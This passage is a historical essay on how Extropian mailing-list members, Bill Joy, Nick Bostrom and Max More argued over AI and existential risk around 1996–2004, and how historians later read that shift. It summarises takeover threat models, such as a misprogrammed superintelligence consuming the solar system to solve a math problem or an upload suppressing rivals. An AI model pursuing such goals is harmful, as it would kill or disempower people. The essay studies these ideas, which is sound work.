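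The principle of optimism was partly a forecast. Extropians expected cures for many ancient human ills, "requiring only that we take charge and create that future". This depended on what people did, so someone could consistently expect it and also believe that a carelessly built superintelligence would kill everybody. A warning that the chance of disaster was high even if people did their best would contradict the forecast. Yudkowsky gave such a warning in March 1999, when he estimated that humanity had at most a 30 percent chance.

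More also used "optimism" to mean a motive, which he summed up as "fueling action with positive expectations". Someone can have this kind of optimism and still think the odds are very bad, as long as there is something worth trying. Voss's "I'll die trying!" fits it well. Clemmensen's calm essay of April 1996 probably fits it worst of the early writings on AI, because it advised readers not to worry, which More would have called passive.

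Finally, the principle required members to stop problems from dominating their thinking and to spread optimism by what they said and did. Someone who came back to the same danger year after year would break this rule even if the danger was real and he was working hard to prevent it. A warning in itself conflicted only with this part of the principle, and only if people kept repeating it.

The rule, like More's evidence from insurance salesmen, suits private life better than a danger that people get only one chance to handle. Worrying too little about such a danger could mean losing everything, which is far worse than the time and good spirits lost by worrying too much.

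A demand to stop the research conflicts with other Extropian ideas as well as optimism. Max More wrote that Extropians "strive to maintain the pace of progress", and the principle of Open Society opposed authoritarian control. This may explain why members discussed Clemmensen's and Bostrom's warnings politely, but Wolcomb's party drew an immediate objection.

### Who called whom a pessimist

Billy Brown made the plainest charge of pessimism in January 1999, when he teased Yudkowsky about nanotechnology. "Nobody does pessimism like a countersphexist, hmm?" he wrote. "Countersphexist" was a label Yudkowsky applied to himself. Brown argued that even a full nuclear war would only set industry back to its level before the Second World War for a couple of decades. He asked "Where do I sign up?" in response to Yudkowsky's plan for a quick success with AI.

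Lyle Burkhead was more serious. In a passage that Yudkowsky (29 March 1999) quoted, he told Yudkowsky and den Otter that their talk of nanowar and Mars colonies sounded as out of touch with reality as Scientology. "This kind of thinking weakens you," he warned, since in business or on a battlefield the one who sees clearly wins. Yudkowsky replied that seeing clearly meant accepting all the possibilities. He asked why, if there was obviously a 1 percent chance that the Earth would be destroyed, the chance could not be 10, 70 or 95 percent, and said that no "mysterious protective field" would save people from their own mistakes. He was right that a discouraging belief can be true, but the fact that a higher chance is possible is no reason to believe in it.

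Others complained that people on the list were too enthusiastic about AI. Yudkowsky (23 July 1999) quoted den Otter, who called the plan to build a seed AI and hope for its benevolence "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Den Otter was surprised that such fierce individualists were so eager to "throw themselves at the mercy of some machine".

A member named Paul agreed with him. Paul wanted to improve human intelligence instead of building AI, and wrote that this issue had done more than anything else to alienate him from the official Extropian and transhumanist movements. He disliked the AI researchers whom he thought most members worshipped, and had found one of them, Marvin Minsky, contemptuous in person. His post is the best evidence that someone who distrusted AI could feel out of place among the Extropians, although he didn't mention anyone calling him a pessimist. He may have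 been less alone than he felt, because More had said in 1996 that he would much rather support systems that augmented human minds.

That August, Yudkowsky told the list that a fairly large percentage of its members were "naive technophiles" who thought they could take "controlled sips from a tidal wave". Finney replied that many of them did not expect a runaway AI at all. Yudkowsky (31 August 1999) then said he had mostly meant people who expected nanotechnology to bring them a Mercedes. When he pointed out its military uses, he said, they repeated the words "active shields", meaning defensive nanomachines, as if these were a magic cure.

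The record is thin and can't show how many people kept quiet or left. The private posts from 1991 to 1996 might contain more evidence. But Wolcomb and den Otter gave members every opportunity to call them gloomy, and most of those who answered argued about what would happen instead.

### Bill Joy and relinquishment

The word "Luddite" did appear in March 2000, when *Wired* published an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist and cofounder of Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) described a conversation that still haunted him, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil said people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots. He wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous research, a step he called relinquishment.

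Clark (14 March 2000) called Joy's warning "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and thought it sad to find it "in the very heart of Silicon Valley". In the longest reply that day, Finney (14 March 2000) complained that Joy had supported his fear of robots only with a quotation from Moravec, and had ignored comparative advantage, which the list had discussed before. He said Joy had also left out the danger of the worldwide monitoring his plan would need, and the deaths of poor people if economic growth stopped. Finney suggested that Joy give away his fortune and spend a few years as a subsistence farmer in Zaire before lecturing anyone about growth.

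Finney's most interesting argument was about the millennium bug. He remembered a slogan from before the new year, "It's not the odds, it's the stakes." Almost nothing happened, and he concluded that the odds had mattered after all and had probably been close to zero. He admitted that he had been fooled. But companies and governments had spent years repairing their software, so the quiet new year is weak evidence of what would have happened if everyone had ignored the warnings.

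Hanson (14 March 2000) considered the essay a sermon and compared Joy to a "grumpy grandpa" who sees that the young are different and concludes that the world is going to hell. He thought Joy's deepest fear was that people who became robots would no longer be human, and asked why that should matter if each generation chose the changes voluntarily. This argument does not apply to the warnings of 1996, because nobody in Clemmensen's scenario chooses anything.

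Some members welcomed Joy's essay. Zero Powers (14 March 2000) was as much in favor of "way-out-tech" as anybody on the list, but he shared Joy's concern. He understood Kurzweil to give humanity a 50 percent chance of avoiding extinction, and he compared this to a coin flip, with immortality and unlimited wealth for heads and global sterilization for tails. He wrote, "I need a little more convincing before I vote to flip that coin." Ken Clements (14 March 2000) thought the essay was well written and expected it to be a watershed, because Joy was telling the public that these technologies were real. But Clements also thought that nobody could stop them, and that species naturally come and go.

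In *Responses to Joy in Wired* (June 2000), a member of the list reported on the 85 letters that the magazine had printed, and was disappointed that its readers had not criticized Joy harshly "as we have done here". Even Kurzweil accepted relinquishment at a "fine-grained" level, as a way to gain time to build defenses. Vinge commented that a kind of relinquishment was probably bad if enforcing it required technology that somebody had not relinquished.

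In May 2000, Max More published a full answer to Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, through Extropy Institute. He complained that Joy had not done his reading. More's own answer named Moravec as Kurzweil's partner in the conversation that haunted Joy, although Joy called the man John and said he argued that robots could not be conscious. More thought relinquishment was both unethical and unworkable, since six billion people would never agree to it and nobody had managed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are much easier to detect than the technologies Joy feared.

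Part of his case was that Joy reasoned like Pascal, who recommended belief in God because the possible loss was infinite. The comparison is easier to follow in symbols. Let r be the amount by which relinquishment lowers the chance of extinction, L the loss if humanity dies out, and C the cost of going without the technologies. Giving them up is worthwhile if

rL > C.

Joy stressed that the harm from a catastrophe could be enormous. More answered that relinquishing the research would do practically nothing to reduce the risk, and would increase it if only responsible people gave the research up, because hateful and authoritarian people would then have it to themselves. In that case, the greater the possible harm, the worse relinquishment would be. More also argued that relinquishment would sacrifice a great deal, since the new technologies might save billions of people from disease and aging.

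The claim that r is negative is convincing for weapons, because their owners can use them for defense. It is less convincing for a superintelligence that its makers can't control, because having built it wouldn't protect them. Responsible builders who go first improve the odds only if their machine is safer than the one someone else would have built.

More granted that people "must continue to address" explosively evolving, unfriendly AI, and he wanted more thought about how to limit it. He remarked that the danger from AI had received less attention than nanotechnology, perhaps because AI seemed to move further away with every step forward. He proposed that people absorb the new machines as quickly and continuously as possible, so that there would be no "us" and "them".

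More could not forgive Joy's tone. He accused Joy of "unbalanced fear-mongering" that could only slow progress and frighten a public already too afraid of genetic engineering. This comes close to enforcing the rule about what to discuss, although he applied it to a famous outsider writing for a mass readership. He also went further than his other arguments required, writing that even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for someone who valued knowledge and progress, because he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". No evidence about danger could have settled that part of his disagreement with Joy. In *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), a press release sent to the media and the list, More announced that Joy "would have us give up our future".

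### Charlie Stross's question

Charlie Stross, a British science-fiction writer on the list, brought up the movement's reputation again in January 2001. He argued that new technologies sometimes have disastrous side effects, and that Extropians would look like idiots if they insisted such technologies were always beneficial. He asked why people associated Extropianism so strongly with "unmitigated optimism" that some circles treated it as a joke.

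More (15 January 2001) replied that there had been a principle of Boundless Expansion but "never" one of boundless optimism. He suggested that the reputation came from being hopeful about things most people regarded as hopeless, like aging and death. He said the movement had publicly shifted towards risks, and cited the answers to Joy and its recent conferences. He admitted that in the early days they had mainly pointed out the good possibilities, "partly because *someone* has to". Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had used nearly the same words to defend keeping track of the threats. Each thought he was supplying what others neglected, but by others More meant the general public and Yudkowsky meant his fellow Extropians.

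Yudkowsky (15 January 2001) told Stross that nobody could call him purely optimistic, since he took pride in pointing out "an ominous cloud of doom" whenever he was the first to spot it. Stross (16 January 2001) conceded that he might have misremembered the principles, which he had last read about 10<sup>8</sup> seconds (a little over three years) before. He had probably read the version that still listed both "Boundless Expansion" and "Dynamic Optimism", and made the mistake that Forste complained of in 1996.

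Another member, Emlyn (2001), argued in *Optimism* that optimism helps people decide when the facts don't settle a question, and that nobody needs it when the outcome is clear. The list had debated nanotechnology at length without settling whether to pursue it, so members had to rely on their values and say, "let's do it". Emlyn thought optimism became worrying when it intruded on questions that the facts could answer. Using optimism to break a tie is reasonable if wrongly going ahead and wrongly holding back would be about equally bad. But if one of those mistakes would kill everybody, uncertainty is a reason to find out more before acting.

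Jim Fehlinger (16 January 2001) thought the problem was instead that some members could contemplate human extinction quite calmly, which he suspected gave people like Joy "the willies". He recalled Kurzweil showing a graph of economic growth on which the Great Depression was a small dip followed by a quick recovery. If machines exterminated humanity and then filled the solar system with computers, he wrote, their own graph of progress might show the extermination as a barely visible glitch.

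Some Extropians could accept a warning completely and remain optimists because their forecast was about intelligence or progress, not the survival of people. Finney (16 January 2001) almost said so in reply. He asked why it should horrify anyone to die and leave machines behind, when people accept dying and leaving children. But parents do not usually expect their children to kill them. Stross (16 January 2001) said he would be "surprised and offended" by anyone who required humans to get out of the way in the name of progress. He added (17 January 2001) that most people want security and that change on this scale would affect them much as a major war would, so it was rational for them to be wary until they understood it better.

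Fehlinger had named Yudkowsky as someone who did not care what happened to humanity once a superintelligence existed. Yudkowsky (16 January 2001) denied this and claimed he had always believed there was no conflict of interest between humanity and the singularity. That is hard to reconcile with his post of July 1999, in which he reminded the list that he had openly declared that his first allegiance was not to humanity. But he also said he had changed some opinions. He now thought that a friendly superintelligence might take additional effort, which he had previously denied, and he had moved his date for the singularity from 2025 to 2008.

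## How transhumanist writings took up the warnings, and how historians read the change

Four months after Charlie Stross asked why people thought Extropians were such optimists, Nick Bostrom sent the list a paper about how humanity might die out. Bostrom (12 May 2001) called it a "presentable version" of a talk he had just given at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organization concerned mainly with nanotechnology. In a notice on Foresight's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he asked for comments and assured readers that he wanted to find the pitfalls so that people could avoid them, not to "welter in gloom and doom".

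Bostrom had been thinking along these lines for years. When den Otter asked what transhumanist organizations could do about the risk of doom, Bostrom (28 August 1998) expected them mainly to educate people, themselves included. He said he would like "risks and downsides" to be much more prominent within transhumanism. The same year, More revised the Extropian principles and told members to dismiss gloom.

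### Bostrom on existential risks

The finished paper, Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, came out in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, formerly the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He classed a stolen car as personal and endurable, and a genocide as local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning it would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what that life could achieve.

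The second half of the definition makes it much broader than extinction. Bostrom distinguished four kinds of disaster:

- **Bangs.** Intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act.
- **Crunches.** People survive but can never become posthuman.
- **Shrieks.** Some form of posthuman life arises, but it is only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable.
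- **Whimpers.** A posthuman civilization gradually loses the things we value.

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He gave it one short paragraph, warning that the builders might mistakenly make a subgoal the machine's highest goal. For example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

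Bostrom's example is very close to Clemmensen's warning of August 1996, but Bostrom explained better how the machine might come to have such a goal. Nobody has to want a superintelligence that values computing power. People may give the machine a problem to solve without telling it that they want to be alive to use the answer. The example also partly answers the objection that a machine with a modest goal has no use for the Sun, because some mathematical problems could use any amount of computing power.

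Bostrom put other dangers from superhuman minds among the shrieks. A small group might control the first superintelligence and choose its goals. An upload might make itself smarter than everyone else and stop them from uploading. Yudkowsky had predicted much the same when den Otter proposed that a group upload together. Bostrom thought that an ordinary war between people and robots of about human ability was extremely unlikely.

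He estimated that the chance of an existential disaster of any kind was at least 25 percent, and perhaps considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion and added that even a 1 percent chance would deserve very serious attention.

### What Bostrom wanted people to do

Bostrom's main practical point was that people can't deal with existential risks by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from an error. They also can't necessarily rely on institutions that grew out of experience with smaller dangers. This directly challenged Hanson, who had told More in 1996 that laws and deterrence would restrain machines as they restrain people.

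Some of the recommendations were mild. Bostrom wanted countries to share the cost of reducing existential risks, and he wanted more research on them, complaining that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly. Other recommendations would have been hard for a libertarian to accept. If persuasion and pressure failed to stop a country from developing dangerous nanotechnology without adequate regulation, Bostrom thought other countries should be ready to use force. As early as 1997 he had defended preemptive strikes in posts to the list. Finney suspected something was wrong with the reasoning behind them, because he saw ethics as distilling long experience of what our actions lead to. Bostrom (5 September 1997) answered that traditional ethics had developed in circumstances very different from those in which the first country with nanotechnology would begin to advance rapidly.

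Bostrom nevertheless wanted to speed up the development of superintelligence. This was part of his proposal for "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the others. He argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later, and that once it existed it could advise them on policy and help them quickly build defenses against nanotechnology. He thought getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, unless it was important to reach superintelligence through uploading.

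This is Yudkowsky's argument for haste, and it has the same weakness, since waiting may leave people better prepared. Bostrom had allowed for that possibility in December 1998 but did not weigh it here. Yudkowsky still agreed with the general idea, and told a member who wanted no risk at all that some risks are necessary because they "can act as tools to reduce other risks" (10 July 2001).

In a footnote, Bostrom accepted what he considered the core of the precautionary principle, that people must act on their best current estimate of a risk even if it may later turn out that there was never any danger. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physics rules this out, but nobody was sure of that then, so Bostrom counted the test as an existential risk. He thought stronger versions of the principle, such as those that assign a burden of proof,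 easily become "unreasonably simplistic", and he did not require either side of a dispute to prove its case.

He also suggested "Maxipok," a rule of thumb that one should maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Under this rule, a risk is acceptable only if every alternative is at least as dangerous. Suppose a superintelligence built today has a 90 percent chance of turning out okay, and never building one leaves an 85 percent chance of avoiding every other disaster. Building it is then the better choice. But if two years of safety work would raise the 90 percent to 94, and there is a 2 percent chance of some other disaster during those years, waiting is better because the chance of an okay outcome is 0.98 × 0.94, or about 92 percent.

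### How the list received the paper

The acknowledgments are the clearest evidence that list members took the paper seriously. Bostrom thanked Hanson, Curt Adams and Brian Atkins for comments. Adams had defended the principle of optimism against Yudkowsky in 1999, and Atkins was from the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found. Bostrom also thanked Bill Joy for discussions, two years after several members had treated Joy as a crank.

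In February 2002 Finney imagined the human race extinct a century later and considered what might have killed it off. He listed ecological collapse, epidemics, biotechnology and the rest of "Bill Joy's unholy trinity", nanotechnology and runaway AI, but wasn't sure how to rank them. Atkins (25 February 2002), who was not a neutral judge, referred him to Bostrom's paper as "one of the more definitive works in this area". Finney's list is striking because in March 2000 he had written the longest attack on Joy's essay. He may still have thought runaway AI unlikely, since he was asking only what would have caused a disaster if one had happened.

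Bostrom's concern for humanity as a whole was harder to reconcile with Extropian individualism. Two days before Bostrom sent the draft, Emlyn had objected when another member assumed that the survival of the species was everyone's highest goal. He wrote that many on the list would call this "fundamentally at odds with extropianism", since they would save themselves first. Sandberg (10 May 2001) agreed that "we owe no allegiance to any abstraction", whether humanity, Western civilization or even progress. But he thought it good for the species or its descendants to survive, because people care about themselves, their children and what they have created.

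Sandberg's reasoning gives an individualist a good motive for preventing extinction, since anything that kills everyone also kills him, but a weaker motive for making sacrifices to prevent it. Bostrom called the reduction of existential risk a global public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they contribute, so self-interested people will tend to leave the work to others.

### "Transhumanist Values"

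Bostrom (2003) included the risks in *Transhumanist Values*, a general statement of what transhumanists stand for. Transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism", he wrote, because people could misuse future technologies to cause enormous harm, including extinction. The core value was the opportunity to explore posthuman ways of living, which required global security, technological progress and wide access. Bostrom called security the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" because extinction would make that exploration impossible.

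Bostrom wanted the chance to become posthuman to be widely available, and people were dying every day without having had it. Other things being equal, he therefore wanted the technologies as soon as possible. He thought the catastrophe that would end the project had to be avoided "at any cost", but he didn't say whether saving a great many lives could ever justify a tiny increase in the risk of extinction.

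Bostrom also rejected the idea that people should be content to make way for something better. He imagined killing all six billion people instantly and painlessly and replacing them with six billion very similar ones. He argued that this would be wrong because everybody now alive would die against their will, and wrote that human beings "are not disposable." The argument also applies if the replacements are machines, and it counters the views of both de Vries, who would not have stood in the way of a superior intelligence, and Finney, who had compared leaving machines behind to leaving children.

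Bostrom still considered transhumanism optimistic in one sense, writing that transhumanists prefer to "do something about it" rather than sit around complaining. He rejected optimism in the sense of an inflated belief in the chance of success. Max More had drawn much the same distinction in 1990, when he separated dynamic optimism from faith, so Bostrom kept more of the old principle than his remark about technological optimism suggests.

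In this essay, Bostrom decides who has to make the case for or against a technology by asking whom it might harm. In his view, people who want to change themselves don't have to justify it to those who find the change disgusting, but society has to be organized so that nobody imposes an unacceptable existential risk on everyone else. He does not say who should decide which risks are unacceptable.

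### More's principles of 2003

More published his own revision, *Principles of Extropy*, in the same year (More, 2003). In it he promised to avoid both complacency and recklessness in the search for continual improvement, and he defined practical optimism as "proaction" rather than blind faith or stagnant pessimism.

More also softened the sentences that Yudkowsky had attacked in January 1999. In 1998, living well had required "dismissing" gloom, defeatism and negativism, but now it required "prevailing over" them. Extropians had previously promised not to let problems dominate their thinking, and now they only "need not" let them. More may have made these small changes for style, but a member who spent all day thinking about dangerous AI would have broken the earlier rule more clearly than the later one.

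More did not mention extinction. He still favored developing powerful technologies cautiously, but the dangers he described most fully came from coercion and central control. He wanted individuals to judge risks for themselves and take responsibility for the results, and he accepted coercing sane adults only for self-protection. Anyone who wanted to stop someone else's experiment would therefore have to justify doing so.

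This works well for someone who wants to try an untested drug but badly for someone who wants to build a superintelligence, because anyone who accepts that risk for himself also accepts it for six billion other people. More's exception for self-protection could in principle justify stopping the builder. Wolcomb had made roughly that argument in 1999, when he wanted to fight tyranny with tyranny.

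Max More also recommended trying many solutions at once and keeping what works, since changes to complex systems have unintended consequences. He was writing about social institutions, where this is sensible advice. Bostrom argued that it fails for the worst technological dangers.

### The Proactionary Principle

In 2004 More turned "proaction" into a rule for public policy, the Proactionary Principle, which he developed during an Extropy Institute online conference as an alternative to the precautionary principle. He started from the importance of people's freedom to innovate and argued that anyone considering a restriction should judge the risk by the available science rather than popular fears, count what people would lose by giving up the technology, and keep the restriction in proportion to the likely harm. In a fuller version the following year, he explicitly put the burden of proof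 on those who propose restrictions and gave known and proven threats priority over hypothetical ones.

The differences are clearest when neither safety nor danger can be proved. Suppose the best estimate is that a new machine has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Under a strict precautionary principle, its builders may not go ahead, because they can't show that it is safe. Under More's principle they probably may, because their critics can't show that it is dangerous. Bostrom would weigh that 10 percent chance against the risks of waiting or doing without the machine.

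More did allow restrictions on activities whose harm was both severe and reasonably probable, so he did not have to ignore such an estimate. But a machine that nobody has built can only be a hypothetical threat, and proof that a superintelligence is dangerous might come too late to be useful. His rule is much better suited to genetically modified crops or new medicines, where people can detect and correct most mistakes.

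A later critic, apparently the sociologist Steve Fuller, used More's vocabulary against Bostrom. In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, apparently in 2015, the critic called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it was "precautionary rather than proactionary". The critic thought a catastrophe was much likelier to kill a large part of humanity than all of it, and regretted that Bostrom did not consider the new prospects that a superintelligence's radical changes might create. Of the later writings, this essay comes closest to the accusation that warning of danger betrays the movement.

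### Was the concern with safety a strategy?

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, came to the opposite conclusion. In her working paper *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023), she argued that concern with existential risk is transhumanism in a more respectable form. Effective altruists try to find the ways of using money and time that do the most good, and many of them give priority to the very long-term future. Gleiberman called the movement a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism.

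Gleiberman's account begins in the late 1990s, when the Extropians' libertarian politics and love of technology were beginning to embarrass people like Bostrom, who wanted academics to take transhumanism seriously. In 2002 the sociologist James Hughes advised transhumanists to emphasize safety and fairness if they wanted public support. Gleiberman argued that transhumanists then "inverted" their optimism, talking about catastrophe while still promoting the same technologies. She called this inoculation, which means admitting a project's faults in advance to protect it from attack.

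Bostrom's paper supports her on an important point, because in it he urged people to get superintelligence early. By his definition, humanity would suffer an existential disaster even if it lived happily for a million years but never became posthuman. Anyone who adopts the term without reading his definition may also be accepting a transhumanist goal.

The dates fit her explanation less well. Clemmensen and Bostrom gave their 1996 warnings to people who already wanted these technologies, so they had nobody to inoculate. In 1998 Bostrom asked for more attention to risks, and in 2001 he circulated his paper, both before Hughes gave his advice. Yudkowsky's present campaign is also hard to see as a way of promoting AI, since he wants a treaty to stop it. Hughes's advice may well have influenced how transhumanists presented themselves, but the usefulness of the warnings to them is little evidence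 that the warnings were insincere.

Gleiberman also accused Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Following the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, she argued that he treats a danger as worth planning for unless somebody can prove that it won't happen. She is partly right, because Bostrom wrote that nuclear war counts as an existential risk so long as we can't be sure that it wouldn't exterminate humanity, and hardly any danger can be ruled out with that much certainty. But he used this test only to decide what belongs on the list of risks. He meant the effort spent on each risk to depend on its probability and on whether people could change it. Gleiberman's criticism is strongest where Bostrom gave no probability, as with badly programmed superintelligence.

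### From optimism to fear?

Gleiberman contrasted the later caution with the "unbridled techno-optimism" of the Extropians. Goertzel had similarly described them in September 2000 as wanting to push ahead with every kind of technology as fast as possible. These descriptions fit many members but leave out the arguments that Clemmensen and Bostrom made within six weeks of the start of the public archive.

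Apolline Taillandier's essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* covers more than the shift its title suggests, describing libertarian, liberal and conservative ways of imagining the posthuman future that range from utopias to warnings of catastrophe. Their themes include revolutionary change, gradual progress through the ethical use of enhancement, and reducing existential risk so that intelligence and civilization survive in the long term.

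This fits the record better than a simple change of mood. The themes also overlap, sometimes within a single essay. In "Transhumanist Values", Bostrom defended individual choice and wanted everyone to have access to enhancement, but put security before both. The word "conservative" suits his insistence in 1998 on putting a premium on human survival, though it is an odd word for people who hoped to leave the human body behind.

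*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of existential risk as an academic subject, dates the field from the early 2000s and divides it into three waves. The first grew out of transhumanism, the second out of effective altruism, and the third out of contact with fields such as disaster studies and environmental science. Beard and Torres warn that the waves did not replace one another and that many scholars have moved between them.

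Their date is reasonable for the start of a field, which needs a definition, publications and eventually salaries. The list had none of these, and its members mostly argued about one danger at a time. But the first wave's concern with machines predates Bostrom's paper by at least five years, and he had been taking part in the argument since 1996.

Maxwell Tabarrok, who read through the list's archive in 2023, was constantly surprised that members in 1996 had already covered so much of the modern debate about AI and existential risk. Many of the arguments were indeed there, but later writers didn't necessarily learn them from the list, and Good, Drexler and Vinge had published some of them earlier. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are the clearest links between the list and the later debate, because both argued on the list and went on to write widely read works.

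The Extropians' views changed in different ways, which counts against the idea that the movement as a whole went from optimism to fear. Several members did become more fearful. Clemmensen went from calm to warning between April and August 1996, Musick had lost his cheerfulness by that November, and Yudkowsky followed in the 2000s. But More worried less about superintelligences in 1998 than he had in 1996, and Hanson's views hardly changed.
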